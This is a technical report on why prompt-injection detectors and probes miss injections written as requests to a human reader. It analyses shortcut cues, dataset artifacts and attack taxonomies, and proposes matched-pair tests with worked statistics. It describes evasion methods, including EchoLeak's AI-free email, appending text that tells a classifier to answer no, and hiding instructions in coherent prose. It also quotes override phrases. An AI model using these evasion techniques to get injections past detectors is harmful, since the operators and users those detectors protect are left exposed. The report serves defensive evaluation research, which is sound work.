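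## What trained classifiers respond to

The overlap between attacks and normal requests limits every text-only detector, but a trained classifier can perform well below that limit. It learns from texts labelled "attack" or "harmless", and any feature that separates the two groups in its training data can become a cue. Such features include override phrases, mentions of an AI, harmful subject matter and even the layout of a dataset. An injection addressed to a person may have none of them, even though it contains an instruction that doesn't belong in the text.

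### How training produces a cue

Training adjusts a classifier's parameters to reduce its errors on labelled examples. Suppose those examples consist of 1,000 attacks and 9,000 harmless texts, and a command to ignore previous instructions appears in 600 of the attacks and 6 of the harmless texts. A classifier that flags every text containing that command catches 600 attacks and wrongly flags 6 harmless texts, without detecting whether an instruction is out of place. Learning to detect that would be much harder and would help mainly with the other 400 attacks.

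*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) traces the surface heuristics of language models fine-tuned to reject malicious prompts to their training data. The labels record that a prompt is malicious but not why, and the attack examples are very regular, with override commands that tend to come late in the prompt. The data also lacks harmless texts that resemble attacks, so training doesn't penalize the model for rejecting them. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) adds that security tasks, such as validating permissions, appear disproportionately in the attack examples. It argues that a model trained this way will carry out a malicious request that contains no trigger words, because the request looks like the harmless examples. Both papers concern the assistant's own model, not a separate screening classifier, but developers train the two on similar labels.

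### Trigger words and mentions of an AI

In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) tested how strongly classifiers react to single words. They compared word frequencies in a set of attacks and a set of harmless prompts, and picked words that ranked much higher among the attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise removed words that had no real link to injection. Li and Liu then had a language model write 339 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three of the remaining words. Each of the four open classifiers they tested, including ProtectAI v2 and Meta's first Prompt Guard, correctly classified fewer than 60% of the sentences as harmless, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

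In one harmless example, a programmer asked whether to ignore a warning in some code. ProtectAI v2 labelled the question an injection, and its attention weights were concentrated on "ignore". Attention weights roughly indicate which words a model draws on, but they are weak evidence of what caused a decision. Li and Liu tested their own classifier more directly. They gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and looked for any that it labelled an attack, since no single word can be one. They then added 1,000 harmless sentences built from those tokens to the training data.

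The newer Prompt Guard 2 models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Biswas ran the 339 sentences through three classifiers, with thresholds that flagged about 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. ProtectAI v2 flagged 46% of the sentences, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model 19%, and the smaller one 13%.

Trigger phrases were even less reliable on GitHub than in the web scan by Khodayari and colleagues. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) searched a month of GitHub posts for 3,721 typical attack phrases. After posts by repository owners and output from AI review tools were excluded, 123 candidates remained, of which 116 were false alarms. In 53 cases the phrase appeared by coincidence in ordinary English, and in 29 someone was reporting or discussing a security problem.

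Developers can also build the addressee into the definition of an attack. Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, the documentation for the first version, defined an injection as text with commands that seem out of place or instructions aimed at a language model. An emailed request to a colleague does not appear to fit either description. Prompt Guard 2 has a narrower target, which Meta describes as explicit override attempts, regardless of whether the text is harmful or likely to work. This also excludes most human-addressed injections. When Prompt Guard 2 misses one, it may be doing what Meta trained it to do, even if the operator installed it to stop injections in general.

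*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and Xu, 2025) reports a related gap in detectors for AI agents that browse the web. Some detectors caught attacks containing explicit instructions with moderate to high accuracy but largely failed on attacks without explicit instructions. That result concerns how explicit an instruction is, which is a separate matter from whom it addresses, since an instruction to a person can be just as explicit as one to a machine.

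### Harmful subject matter and ordinary surroundings

Biswas designed a two-by-two test to find out whether detectors respond to what an injection is about or to the presence of an instruction in a document. The test used instructions with harmful and harmless wording, and presented each kind both alone and inside a fixed set of host documents. The harmful injections insert scams or misinformation. The harmless-sounding ones change how the assistant answers, for example by having it translate or encode its reply. The table gives the average scores.

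| Detector | Harmless wording, alone | Harmless wording, in a document | Harmful wording, alone | Harmful wording, in a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

An instruction becomes an indirect injection when an attacker puts it in a document, so a detector that recognised injections should give higher scores in the document columns. The only increase was from 0.001 to 0.005. Biswas concludes that the detectors are **content-keyed**, meaning they react to harmful or attack-like content rather than to misplaced instructions.

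That fits the larger Prompt Guard 2 well. Harmful wording raised its average score from 0.001 to 0.105 for instructions on their own and from 0.005 to 0.072 for instructions in documents, even though Meta says harmfulness isn't part of its definition. It fits ProtectAI v2 less well. That classifier scored harmless-sounding instructions on their own more than twice as high as harmful ones, so harmful subject matter can't be its main cue. Its scores depended far more on whether the instructions were in a document, which cut the average for harmless wording to about a seventh. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 gave low scores throughout.

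These averages can't be read as miss rates, because a few high scores can pull up an average. ProtectAI v2 averaged 0.070, above the 0.028 threshold Biswas set for it, yet it missed most harmless-sounding injections in the main study. The two-by-two test also includes no documents without instructions. Elsewhere in the study, ProtectAI v2 flagged 40% of these clean documents, and its AUROC on the harmless-sounding injections was 0.42, so a random clean document outscored a random document with such an injection more often than not.

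Placing instructions in a document makes the input both longer and more ordinary, and either change could have lowered ProtectAI v2's scores. Biswas separated the two effects by padding the same harmless-sounding instructions with up to 600 characters of either a coherent, harmless document or neutral filler of the same length. With no padding, the two conditions gave the same score. At 600 characters, ProtectAI v2 averaged 0.007 in coherent text and 0.600 in filler, so length can't explain the drop. The larger Prompt Guard 2 stayed near zero in both conditions, as one would expect if the harmless wording didn't trigger it even without padding.

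Biswas describes the effect on ProtectAI v2 as camouflage. It is also possible that the classifier scores filler itself as suspicious, since scores rose in filler as they fell in coherent text. The practical consequence for email is similar under either explanation, because attackers can easily write coherent business prose. The effect may also be relevant to Permiso's experience with Copilot, where adding legitimate business text helped an injection that addressed the assistant by name. But Biswas's documents were short. The inputs with an embedded instruction had a median length of 19 tokens and a maximum of 206, whereas EchoLeak's email had many sections.

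Biswas labels the two-by-two, padding and added-text results exploratory because the hypotheses came after the main results. These exploratory results need repeating with other detectors and documents.

### Adding text that addresses the detector

The two-by-two and padding tests varied the subject of an instruction and its surroundings, but neither was designed to vary whom the text addressed. The added-text test comes closer, because Biswas kept the payload and the host document the same and appended a passage telling the classifier to answer no.

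| Detector | Average score before | Average score after | Miss rate before | Miss rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.029 | 0.353 | 55.7% | 4.3% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.176 | 0.666 | 68.1% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as judge | 0.049 | 0.017 | 70.8% | 80.9% |

The first two detectors only classify text and can't obey an instruction, so the passage could affect them only through its wording. Adding it made them catch most of what they had missed, even though the attack itself was unchanged. Of the three tests, this one gives the most direct evidence about the addressee's effect, because only it added text plainly meant for a machine. The EchoLeak attack made the opposite change by keeping every mention of AI out of its email.

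The comparison still isn't a matched pair, because Biswas didn't test an equally commanding note to a colleague, saying that the content was verified and that the answer must be no. Such a note might also have raised the scores. Biswas attributes the rise to the passage's commanding, "injection-shaped vocabulary" and doesn't single out its addressee. The original attacks weren't written as messages to people either, so the miss rates in the "before" column are not rates for human-addressed injections. An attacker who removes the mention of a machine but leaves other attack-like wording may gain much less than the table suggests.

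### Cues from the format of a dataset

A classifier can also learn to recognise which dataset a text came from. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, studied this in probes, which are classifiers that read a language model's activations. The probes were trained on about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless text, such as emails from the energy company Enron. For those datasets, any feature that identifies the source of a text also identifies its label.

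Researchers usually test a detector on examples held back from the same datasets it trained on. Fomin compared this with testing on a dataset left out of training entirely. For the probe on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.912, and across four models it fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. A probe trained on Enron emails correctly passed 99.2% of the Enron emails it was tested on, while one that had never seen any passed 82.6%, although the two figures come from different samples.

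To find features tied to particular datasets, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, of which only a few are active for any given text. A simple classifier then assigns each feature a weight, which is positive if the feature counts towards "attack". Let w be the weight when the classifier trains on all the datasets, and w₋ᵢ the weight when it trains without dataset i. The feature's **retention** is

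r = min over i of (w₋ᵢ / w).

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0, which falls to 1.8 without one dataset and to 0.2 without another. Its retention is 0.2 / 2.0 = 0.1, so nearly all of its weight depends on the second dataset. A retention near 1 means that the weight falls little, if at all, whichever dataset is removed, and a negative retention means that removing a dataset makes the weight change sign. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was 0.5 or lower.

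Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 44% on Google's Gemma-3-27B. On Llama, raising the retention cutoff from 0.3 to 0.7 increases the share from 14% to 56%. A feature with low retention isn't necessarily spurious, because it could reflect a real kind of attack that only one dataset contains. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts depended on Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a password. Every prompt in Mosscap carried the same system prompt, so those six features might reflect either a real form of attack or the repeated text.

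Fomin also trained a classifier to name the dataset each prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, against 5.6% for guessing among 18 datasets, which is more direct evidence that the datasets are easy to tell apart. Learning these differences could particularly hurt detection of injections addressed to people. If all the business email in the training data is harmless, a detector can learn that business email is safe and miss attacks that imitate it. However, another dataset in Fomin's collection consisted entirely of email attacks in a fixed "Subject" and "Body" layout, so a probe could also have learned to associate that layout with attacks.

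Fomin tried seven standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on its datasets, including training it against a second classifier that predicted the dataset, giving small datasets more weight, and balancing attacks with harmless texts. Results on unseen datasets changed by −1.75 to +0.7 percentage points, far too little to close the gap. The worst result came from deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. Detection improved by 21.4 points on one dataset of email attacks but fell by 34.4 points on attacks placed in the output of software tools. Deleting the same number of random directions had almost no effect, so some of the information that identifies a dataset seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack.

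Fomin explicitly declines to conclude that shortcuts cause the drop in performance on new datasets. Removing all 14 shortcuts from the Llama classifier changed its AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features made up for them. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026), in *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability*, found comparable redundancy in a text classifier from Protect AI. When they disabled six of its most influential attention heads, the components that combine information from different words, it caught only 257 fewer of about 10,000 attacks. Deleting a few bad features is therefore unlikely to repair a detector.

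Weak evidence suggests that text classifiers also score better on datasets used to train them. Protect AI says in its *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* that ProtectAI v2 does not detect jailbreaks, yet Biswas found that it caught most of the jailbreaks in one public dataset. Bouger and colleagues list that dataset among the training data of a ProtectAI classifier, but they link to the first version, and Protect AI has not fully disclosed the training data for the second. When a user asked about the data, in an exchange timesler recorded in *Details of training dataset(s)*, the company mentioned only public datasets and custom injections.

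A text's format can also affect whether a detector catches an injection. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injections in web pages, reports that recall fell by about 14 to 16 percentage points when detectors received pages in Markdown, a simple text format, even though the pages still contained the whole injection.

### Detectors that flag almost any instruction

Different training data can have the opposite effect and make a detector flag instructions to people far too often. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, trained probes on six open models acting as agents in simulated banking, office, chat and travel applications. In the standard training data, the attack examples came from moments when the agent had just read an injection, and the harmless examples came from other moments in the same attacked sessions. The two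 groups therefore differed in timing and length as well as content. A baseline given only seven numbers about the conversation's position and length reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) found the same problem in an agent that reads screens, where a baseline using only metadata reached 1.000.

Kale and Vishwanath then replaced the injections with harmless instructions to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. The standard probes flagged a median of 90% of these instructions in applications they had trained on. They also flagged 98% of harmless notices laid out like an attack, and 98% of real attacks after the researchers removed the formatted block that addressed the agent. Such a probe might well catch an injection addressed to a person, but only because it would flag most ordinary requests too.

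The researchers added two kinds of harmless example to the training data: the same moments without an injection, and harmless notices in the attack's layout. Together with some changes to the attack examples and the classifier, this cut false alarms on the instructions to people from 90% to 33%, although the training data contained no such instructions. The new probes still flagged 96% of the stripped attacks. In applications that were new to them, they flagged only 15% of the harmless instructions but also only 58% of the stripped attacks. The added examples also cut a simple text-only filter's false alarms on the harmless notices from 81% to 4%. Kale and Vishwanath did not test Prompt Guard, and none of their attacks imitated a colleague's email, but their results show that the cue a detector learns depends on which harmless texts its developer includes.

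A detector trained to recognise whether an injection is present can be better at catching attacks that fail than attacks that succeed. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* tested PIShield, a probe trained on clean and injected prompts. On Alibaba's model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its AUROC was 0.898 for attacks that the model ignored and 0.637 for attacks that it followed. Attention Tracker, which measures how far a model's attention moves away from the user's instruction, showed the reverse pattern, with 0.691 for ignored attacks and 0.949 for followed ones. One plausible reason for PIShield's result is that conspicuous attacks are easier both for the detector to recognise and for the model to resist. If so, dropping the obvious wording may make an attack both harder to detect and more likely to succeed.

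All of these experiments used detectors that outsiders can download or build, and none tested Microsoft's. EchoLeak's success is equally consistent with a classifier that relies on mentions of an AI and one that, like ProtectAI v2, gives low scores to instructions in coherent text. A developer with access to Prompt Shields could repeat the added-text test on it, but the result might not apply to the classifier inside Copilot.

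## Building a test that isolates who the message addresses

To find out how much the addressee matters, an evaluator has to change only the addressee. This is hard because an attacker who rewrites an injection as a note to a colleague usually also drops the attack phrases and often chooses a more innocent-sounding request.

### Three properties that tests often mix

Tests often fail to separate whom a text addresses from whether it contains a known injection phrase (such as "ignore previous instructions") and whether its payload sounds harmful. Published attacks often address a machine, use a known phrase and carry a harmful-sounding payload, but each feature can occur without the others. An attacker might politely ask an AI system to reply in French, which addresses a machine but uses no injection phrase and sounds harmless. A fraudster's email telling an accountant to ignore previous payment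 instructions and use a new bank account has an injection phrase and a harmful payload, but it addresses a person.

If a detector catches blatant attacks on an AI but misses polite emails to an employee, any of the three properties could explain the difference. Biswas's comparison of harmful and harmless-sounding instructions varied the payload, and Li and Liu's sentences varied the trigger words, but neither measured the effect of the addressee.

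Some injections, such as a plain command to recommend a book in the middle of an email, address neither a person nor a machine. If a classifier misses one, the miss is not evidence about human-addressed injections, even though the command never mentions an AI.

### What two current taxonomies record

PIAtlas, the taxonomy that Damianakis and Psounis published in October 2026, classifies attacks by how the attacker builds the text, rather than by what it requests or how it reaches the model. Its six classes are instruction manipulation, structural spoofing (imitating a trusted source), obfuscation, social engineering, scenario framing and output coercion (constraining the form of the response). These divide into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. One sub-technique, "address to the reader", almost exactly matches the human-addressed injection. The attacker addresses a human reader and doesn't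 mention AI, but the model still acts on the text. Of the thirteen public incidents they coded, only EchoLeak has this label. In three others, the attacker addressed the assistant by name.

The published labels don't show how common such attacks are in test collections. Damianakis and Psounis had a language model label 8,663 attack templates from thirteen benchmarks and one competition, but only by technique. Attacks that address a human reader are labelled "indirect phrasing", but so are remarks aimed openly at the model, so the label can't separate the two. The technique labels are also noisy. When one of the researchers labelled 300 records independently, only 56% received exactly the same set of techniques as the model had given them. However, the model quoted the words that led to each label, so someone could sort the indirect-phrasing records by addressee without starting again.

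The taxonomy Chang and colleagues published in November 2026 has nine dimensions, including whether the system trusts the source, whether the user can see the text, whether the instruction depends on a condition, and whether the instruction shares a topic with the user's task. The table compares the two taxonomies.

| Property | PIAtlas | Nine dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the text addresses | Named as a sub-technique, but not labelled separately | Not recorded |
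| Known override phrases | Labelled as a technique | Not recorded |
| Harmful-sounding payload | Deliberately left out, with the attacker's goal | Not recorded |

Chang and colleagues include a dimension in their taxonomy only if it is distinct from the others and changing it affects what a defence can handle, must observe or has to assume. They say others can extend the taxonomy, and the addressee may well qualify as a new dimension, given what happened with EchoLeak. The existing nine dimensions are a useful checklist for matched pairs, because both versions in a pair should receive the same label on every dimension.

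Both taxonomies show gaps in existing benchmarks. Damianakis and Psounis found that four common tests of AI agents (AgentDojo, InjecAgent, ASB and AgentDyn) each use only two to four of the six classes, and that none contains a template with a false scenario. A defence's score on one of these tests therefore covers only part of the attack space. Chang and colleagues found that, of the 144 possible pairings of categories from nine two-way dimensions, 19 appear in none of the nine benchmarks they examined.

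A benchmark could cover all six PIAtlas classes and still contain no human-addressed attacks. Addressing the reader falls under instruction manipulation, a class that already appears in 99% of the benchmark templates Damianakis and Psounis labelled.

### What counts as an attack when the words suit a person

An evaluator has to label each message before scoring a detector on it. The same words can be an attack or a legitimate request, so the evaluator has to specify who sent the message, what the user asked the assistant to do and what the assistant can access, and then label the whole situation. Two annotators who see only the text could reasonably disagree about the label.

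Some labelling rules exclude human-addressed attacks. In their web study, Khodayari and colleagues counted only text that worked as an instruction to a machine. A reviewer who applied that rule could easily have classified EchoLeak's email as ordinary correspondence.

A workable rule for email is to count a message as an attack if the sender has no right to what they request and an assistant that complied would go beyond what its user asked. The evaluator should also check that assistants sometimes comply. If they never do, the message may still be phishing, but it isn't a working injection.

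To make this check, Biswas had two open models summarise each injected document and measured how often they carried out the injected instruction. The models also summarised the documents without injections, and Biswas subtracted the rate at which the same behaviour appeared there. A matched-pair test needs this check for both versions, because the assistant may ignore a message once it is rewritten for a human reader, and missing that version would then be less dangerous.

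### Three errors that Biswas corrected

Biswas reports discarding three tests of how well detectors catch indirect injections before building a usable one. Each of the discarded tests would have produced a misleading result.

The earliest attempt scored the injected instructions without any surrounding email or document. In an actual indirect injection, the detector receives the instruction as part of other text, so Biswas began placing each instruction at the end of a host document. Scoring the instruction alone can still help explain why a detector fails, as it did for ProtectAI v2, but it doesn't give a miss rate for email. To measure that rate, the evaluator should submit the whole message as the detector would receive it in use.

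Biswas then tried a purpose-built detector trained on standalone prompts. It flagged nearly every realistic document, with or without an injection, and its AUROC was about 0.62. The detector had learned to recognise unfamiliar kinds of text. Its recall looked excellent, so the problem was visible only when it was tested on harmless documents. Biswas switched to released detectors that had not been trained on those prompts.

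The remaining error came from the attack collection. BIPIA, a benchmark from Microsoft, contains harmless emails, tables and other content, and instructions to insert at the start, middle or end. Some instructions promote scams or misinformation, and some change the form of the assistant's answer, such as by reversing the text. Many others request everyday tasks, such as recommending a book. When Biswas included them all, the detectors gave attacks and harmless documents about the same scores. A detector is arguably correct to give a request for a book recommendation a low score, so Biswas dropped the everyday tasks and kept 60 harmful instructions and 150 that change the answer's form.

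Biswas's main measure did not reveal the problem. It is the average of 1 − *p* over the missed attacks, where *p* is the detector's score, and it shows how confidently the detector passed them. It was about 0.99 with both the bare instructions and the full BIPIA collection, and between 0.99 and 1.00 in the final study. Since a missed attack had to score below a threshold of 0.028 or less, the measure could not fall below about 0.97. The lack of any difference between the scores of attacks and harmless documents revealed the error.

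Whether the everyday tasks count as attacks depends on the definition. If an assistant recommends a book the user didn't ask for, it has followed an outsider's instruction. *Passing the Test You Trained On* keeps these cases, which is reasonable if the goal is to learn whether a detector can recognise any misplaced instruction. Biswas's filtered collection removes them, which makes it better for measuring dangerous misses but leaves fewer instructions that would make sense to a human reader. One person might well ask another to recommend a book, but is much less likely to ask for a reply in code.

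A test of human-addressed injections should therefore use payloads that an employee might receive and that would do damage if an assistant carried them out for an outsider, such as requests to forward a contract, share a folder or change a supplier's bank details.

### Which harmless messages to compare with

Li and Liu's NotInject test set contains 339 harmless sentences with trigger words, to show whether a detector raises false alarms because of vocabulary alone. By Biswas's count, the sentences have a median length of 21 tokens and a maximum of 57. They are short, standalone prompts, so they don't resemble emails or other documents.

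A detector could classify every sentence in NotInject as harmless and still flag any email in which someone asks for a file. Another could classify both NotInject and a collection of newsletters as harmless only because it never reacts to requests between people, and it would miss every injection addressed to a person. To detect these failures, the evaluator needs harmless emails that contain real requests, such as colleagues asking for documents, managers asking for figures, or customers asking for copies of invoices. A general email archive helps only if the evaluator selects such messages from it.

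A detector's apparent quality can depend heavily on the harmless text used to test it. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of harmless business emails, but 30.1% of the harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo and 66.9% of those from τ-bench, a simulation of customer-service agents. Another open classifier, PIGuard, gave the maximum score of 1.00 to a message confirming that a password had been updated. An evaluator who set the threshold on emails alone would greatly underestimate the false alarms in an assistant that also reads tool outputs.

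### What existing collections leave out

An evaluator who looks for real injections by searching for known phrases will find only the injections that contain them. Suppose 1,000 web pages contain injections, and 400 of them use a known phrase. A search that finds 90% of those 400 collects 360 pages. A detector that looks for the same phrases would score close to 100% on this collection but catch at most 40% of the attacks across all 1,000 pages.

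Khodayari and colleagues built their web collection by searching for 3,963 phrases. They gathered phrases from research papers, industry reports and public demonstrations, then swapped in alternative verbs and objects to produce the full list. They considered machine-learning detectors but found them too expensive to run on more than a billion pages. Of the injections they confirmed, 99% tried to override the model's task directly, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of all cases. These figures are accurate for the collection, but they partly reflect what the researchers searched for.

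The same problem affects the study's finding that most of the instructions target machines rather than humans. The researchers infer this because about 70% of the instructions were in parts of a page that a browser doesn't display. However, they had searched for phrases typical of attacks on AI systems and then kept only text that functioned as an instruction to one. The study therefore can't show how much human-addressed text attackers also write, though it can show how they deliver openly machine-directed text. Evaluators could reduce this bias by collecting cases in which an assistant did something its user hadn't requested, and then examining the text that led to it.

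WAInjectBench, the web-agent benchmark by Liu and colleagues, includes attacks without explicit instructions, so it seems at first to fill the gap. Two annotators examined its 991 malicious texts and counted a text as having explicit instructions only if both agreed, which left 390 without them. Detectors largely failed on attacks of this kind. The benchmark compares these attacks with harmless text of the same kinds, such as captions, emails and page text.

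However, all 390 texts come from two attacks. Of these, 204 are misleading captions that software wrote for product images an attacker had altered. The other 186 come from page elements designed to make an agent enter a user's personal details. The benchmark has only 31 malicious emails and messages, and all of them contain explicit instructions. The detectors' failure therefore shows a weakness with implicit manipulation on web pages, but the results don't directly measure how detectors handle an email that gives a human reader an explicit instruction. The implicit and explicit texts also come from different types of attack, so either the type of attack or the lack of explicit instructions could explain the failure.

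### Writing the matched pairs

The evaluator chooses a host email and a payload, here a request to forward a contract, and writes the request twice. One version asks the recipient by name to forward the contract, and the other asks the recipient's AI assistant to do it. Both requests appear at the same point in the email and are nearly the same length. Neither contains an override phrase, because if only the AI-addressed version included a command to ignore previous instructions, the two versions would differ in more than who they address.

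Rewriting the message can introduce other differences. A writer may naturally give an employee a reason for the request, as Aim did when it cited compliance in the EchoLeak email, but leave the reason out when addressing a machine. The human-addressed version would then also contain social engineering. Damianakis and Psounis show that such properties can be separated. They write the same request, to email meeting notes to an outside address, once for each of their six classes, and change only one part of the text each time.

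A language model could produce the variants if the evaluator checks them. Chang and colleagues had a model rewrite 40 attacks from AgentDojo to have three chosen properties, and checked the results with an automated labeller. The labeller accepted 35 at the first attempt and the other five within three attempts. The attack success rate against an assistant with no added defence rose from 0% for the originals to 17.5% for the variants. Since all three properties changed together, the experiment doesn't show which of them helped the attacker.

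A version that addresses nobody is also useful. If a detector catches the AI-addressed version much more often than the other two, mentioning a machine probably raises the score. If the human-addressed version has the lowest recall instead, something about addressing a person may be lowering the score.

### Calculating the gap

Suppose an evaluator runs 200 matched pairs through a detector with a fixed threshold. The figures are invented.

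| | Caught when human-addressed | Missed when human-addressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught when AI-addressed | 66 | 114 | 180 |
| Missed when AI-addressed | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 130 | 200 |

The detector catches 180 of the 200 AI-addressed messages (90% recall) and 70 of the 200 human-addressed messages (35% recall), a gap of 55 percentage points.

**McNemar's test** checks whether a gap like this could easily arise by chance. It ignores the 66 pairs in which the detector caught both versions and the 16 in which it missed both, since they don't favour either version. That leaves 118 pairs with different results. If the addressee made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and about 59 would fall on each side. Let b be the number caught only when AI-addressed and c the number caught only when human-addressed. The test statistic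 is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (114 − 4)² / (114 + 4) ≈ 102.5.

Chance would produce a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so a value of 102.5 practically rules out chance. If few pairs have different results, the evaluator should calculate the coin-toss probability exactly instead of using this approximation.

McNemar's test doesn't give the size of the effect, so the evaluator also needs a confidence interval for the gap. With n pairs, the standard error is

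√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(118 − 60.5) / 200 ≈ 0.038.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 7.4 points, so the 95% interval is about 48 to 62 points. Treating the two versions as unrelated samples would give almost the same interval, 47 to 63. In this example, the main benefit of pairing is that the payload and host email can't explain the gap, because they are the same in both versions.

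Two hundred pairs may be too few to detect a small effect. If the detector caught 20 messages only when they were addressed to an AI and 10 only when they were addressed to a person, the gap would be 5 points, but the statistic would be only 3.3, below the usual cut-off.

The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent. An evaluator who places each of 20 payloads in 10 host emails has 200 pairs but only 20 different requests. In the extreme case, where the payload alone determines the result, the test has 20 independent observations and the interval widens to about 32 to 78 points. Writing more payloads is then more useful than adding host emails.

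McNemar's test needs only a yes or no for each message, so it would work on Microsoft's Prompt Shields, which doesn't return a score. If a detector does return scores, the evaluator can also compare the two scores within each pair to find changes too small to move a score across the threshold.

### Harmless twins

The 55-point gap has two possible explanations. The detector may be better at recognising attacks that address an AI, or it may give any text that addresses an AI a higher score. To tell these apart, the evaluator needs a harmless twin of each version, which keeps the host email and the form of address but replaces the payload with a routine request that the sender is entitled to make. For example, the AI-addressed twin might ask the recipient's assistant to suggest a meeting time.

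The requests in the twins need to differ from those in the attacks, because a detector that reads only the text can't tell identical messages apart. Identical requests from different senders are mainly useful for testing detectors that can also read the context.

Suppose the detector flags 60 of the 200 AI-addressed twins and 4 of the 200 human-addressed ones.

| Version | Recall | False-positive rate on twins | Recall minus false-positive rate |
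|---|---|---|---|
| AI-addressed | 90% | 30% | 60 points |
| Human-addressed | 35% | 2% | 33 points |

Recall is 55 points higher for the AI-addressed attacks, but the false-positive rate is also 28 points higher, so the difference in the last column is only 27 points. An evaluator who tested only attacks would have overestimated how much better the detector distinguishes AI-addressed attacks from harmless text.

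The evaluator should set the threshold beforehand, on a separate collection of ordinary mail, because an office has to choose its threshold before attacks arrive. *Passing the Test You Trained On* sets each threshold on the same harmless texts it uses for evaluation, and notes that this favours the detectors. The evaluator can also give each version its own threshold, so that the detector flags 1% of that version's twins, and then compare recall. This shows how well the detector could separate attacks from harmless requests, while the single threshold shows how it would perform in the office.

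Two hundred harmless messages are too few to set the detector's threshold accurately for a 1% false-positive rate. The detector would flag only two of them, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 3.6%. If it flagged 20 out of 2,000, the range would narrow to about 0.6% to 1.5%. The evaluator therefore needs a few thousand ordinary emails to set the threshold, in addition to the twins.

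### The closest published tests

No published study appears to have tested matched pairs of messages that differ only in whom they address. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used pairs of emails, but both emails in each pair mentioned an assistant. Kale and Vishwanath came closer by removing the block of text that addressed the agent from real attacks, but this also changed the layout, and they tested probes rather than ordinary text classifiers. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* places its attacks in the same kind of task and compares every detector on the same 1,000 harmless prompts, which makes the detectors comparable but doesn't isolate the addressee.

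*Passing the Test You Trained On* comes closest in method. AgentDojo includes the correct sequence of tool calls for each of its tasks, such as reading a calendar or searching a mailbox. The study runs these calls without a language model, once with clean data and again with an attack inserted wherever an outsider could write. If a tool's output differs between the two runs, the study labels the output from the attacked run as injected. Searching the output for the attack text would be less reliable, because AgentDojo wraps long lines.

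This holds the task, the tool calls and the surrounding data constant, and varies only whether an attack is present. An evaluator could produce matched pairs in realistic tool output by running the same calls a third time with the payload rewritten for a human reader. AgentDojo's office tasks would suit this better than the study's version of τ-bench, where the attacker controls only a product name, which is unlikely to contain a note to a colleague.

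## Measured miss rates and how they are calculated

In the **frozen-threshold protocol**, the evaluator sets a detector's threshold on one collection of texts and keeps it for all the others, as an office using the detector would have to. Biswas used 399 harmless prompts to set each detector's threshold at a 1% false-positive rate, then ran the detectors on other kinds of text at those thresholds. With so few prompts, the true false-positive rate on similar prompts could be from about 0.3% to 2.6%.

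### One threshold, several kinds of text

The table gives the results for the three small classifiers and the judge built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | Qwen judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Miss rate** | | | | |
| Direct injections, same dataset as the 399 prompts | 55% | 53% | 84% | 31% |
| Jailbreaks | 14% | 1% | 8% | 8% |
| Harmful injections in documents | 65% | 22% | 90% | 47% |
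| Harmless-sounding injections in documents | 69% | 69% | 97% | 80.5% |
| **False-positive rate** | | | | |
| The 399 harmless prompts | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Harmless prompts from the jailbreak dataset | 1% | 17% | 20% | 9% |
| Documents without injections | 40% | 15% | 3% | 0.1% |
| NotInject sentences | 46% | 19% | 13% | 3% |

The three classifiers caught most jailbreaks. They did worst on the 150 harmless-sounding injections, which add no harmful content but redirect the assistant to reply in code, ciphers, reversed text, emoji or another language. With only 150 examples, the two 69% figures could each be anywhere from 62% to 77%. Translation is the one request of the five that a colleague might plausibly make, and the two larger classifiers missed it most often. ProtectAI v2 missed 27 of 30 translation requests, and the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed 25. Thirty examples are too few to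 establish a pattern, but the result is evidence against the idea that ordinary requests are easier to catch.

ProtectAI v2 flagged 31% of the documents with harmless-sounding injections and 40% of the clean ones, so it did worse than flagging documents at random.

### When a new threshold helps

Biswas also reset each threshold so that the classifier flagged 1% of the clean documents. Most operators could not do this, yet the miss rates on harmless-sounding injections still rose to 99% for ProtectAI v2, 96% for the larger Prompt Guard 2 and 100% for the smaller one. At the frozen thresholds, the classifiers had caught some attacks only because they were also flagging clean documents. ProtectAI v2 gave more than 1% of the clean documents nearly the maximum score, which raised its new threshold to 1.000.

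No threshold would have made these classifiers reliable, because their scores for attacks and clean documents overlap. Their AUROCs on this task were 0.42, 0.63 and 0.59. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports a similar failure in a fine-tuned DeBERTa classifier. Even when the researchers chose the threshold using the difficult harmless texts in the test, they couldn't reduce false positives on those texts to 5% and still catch half of the attacks.

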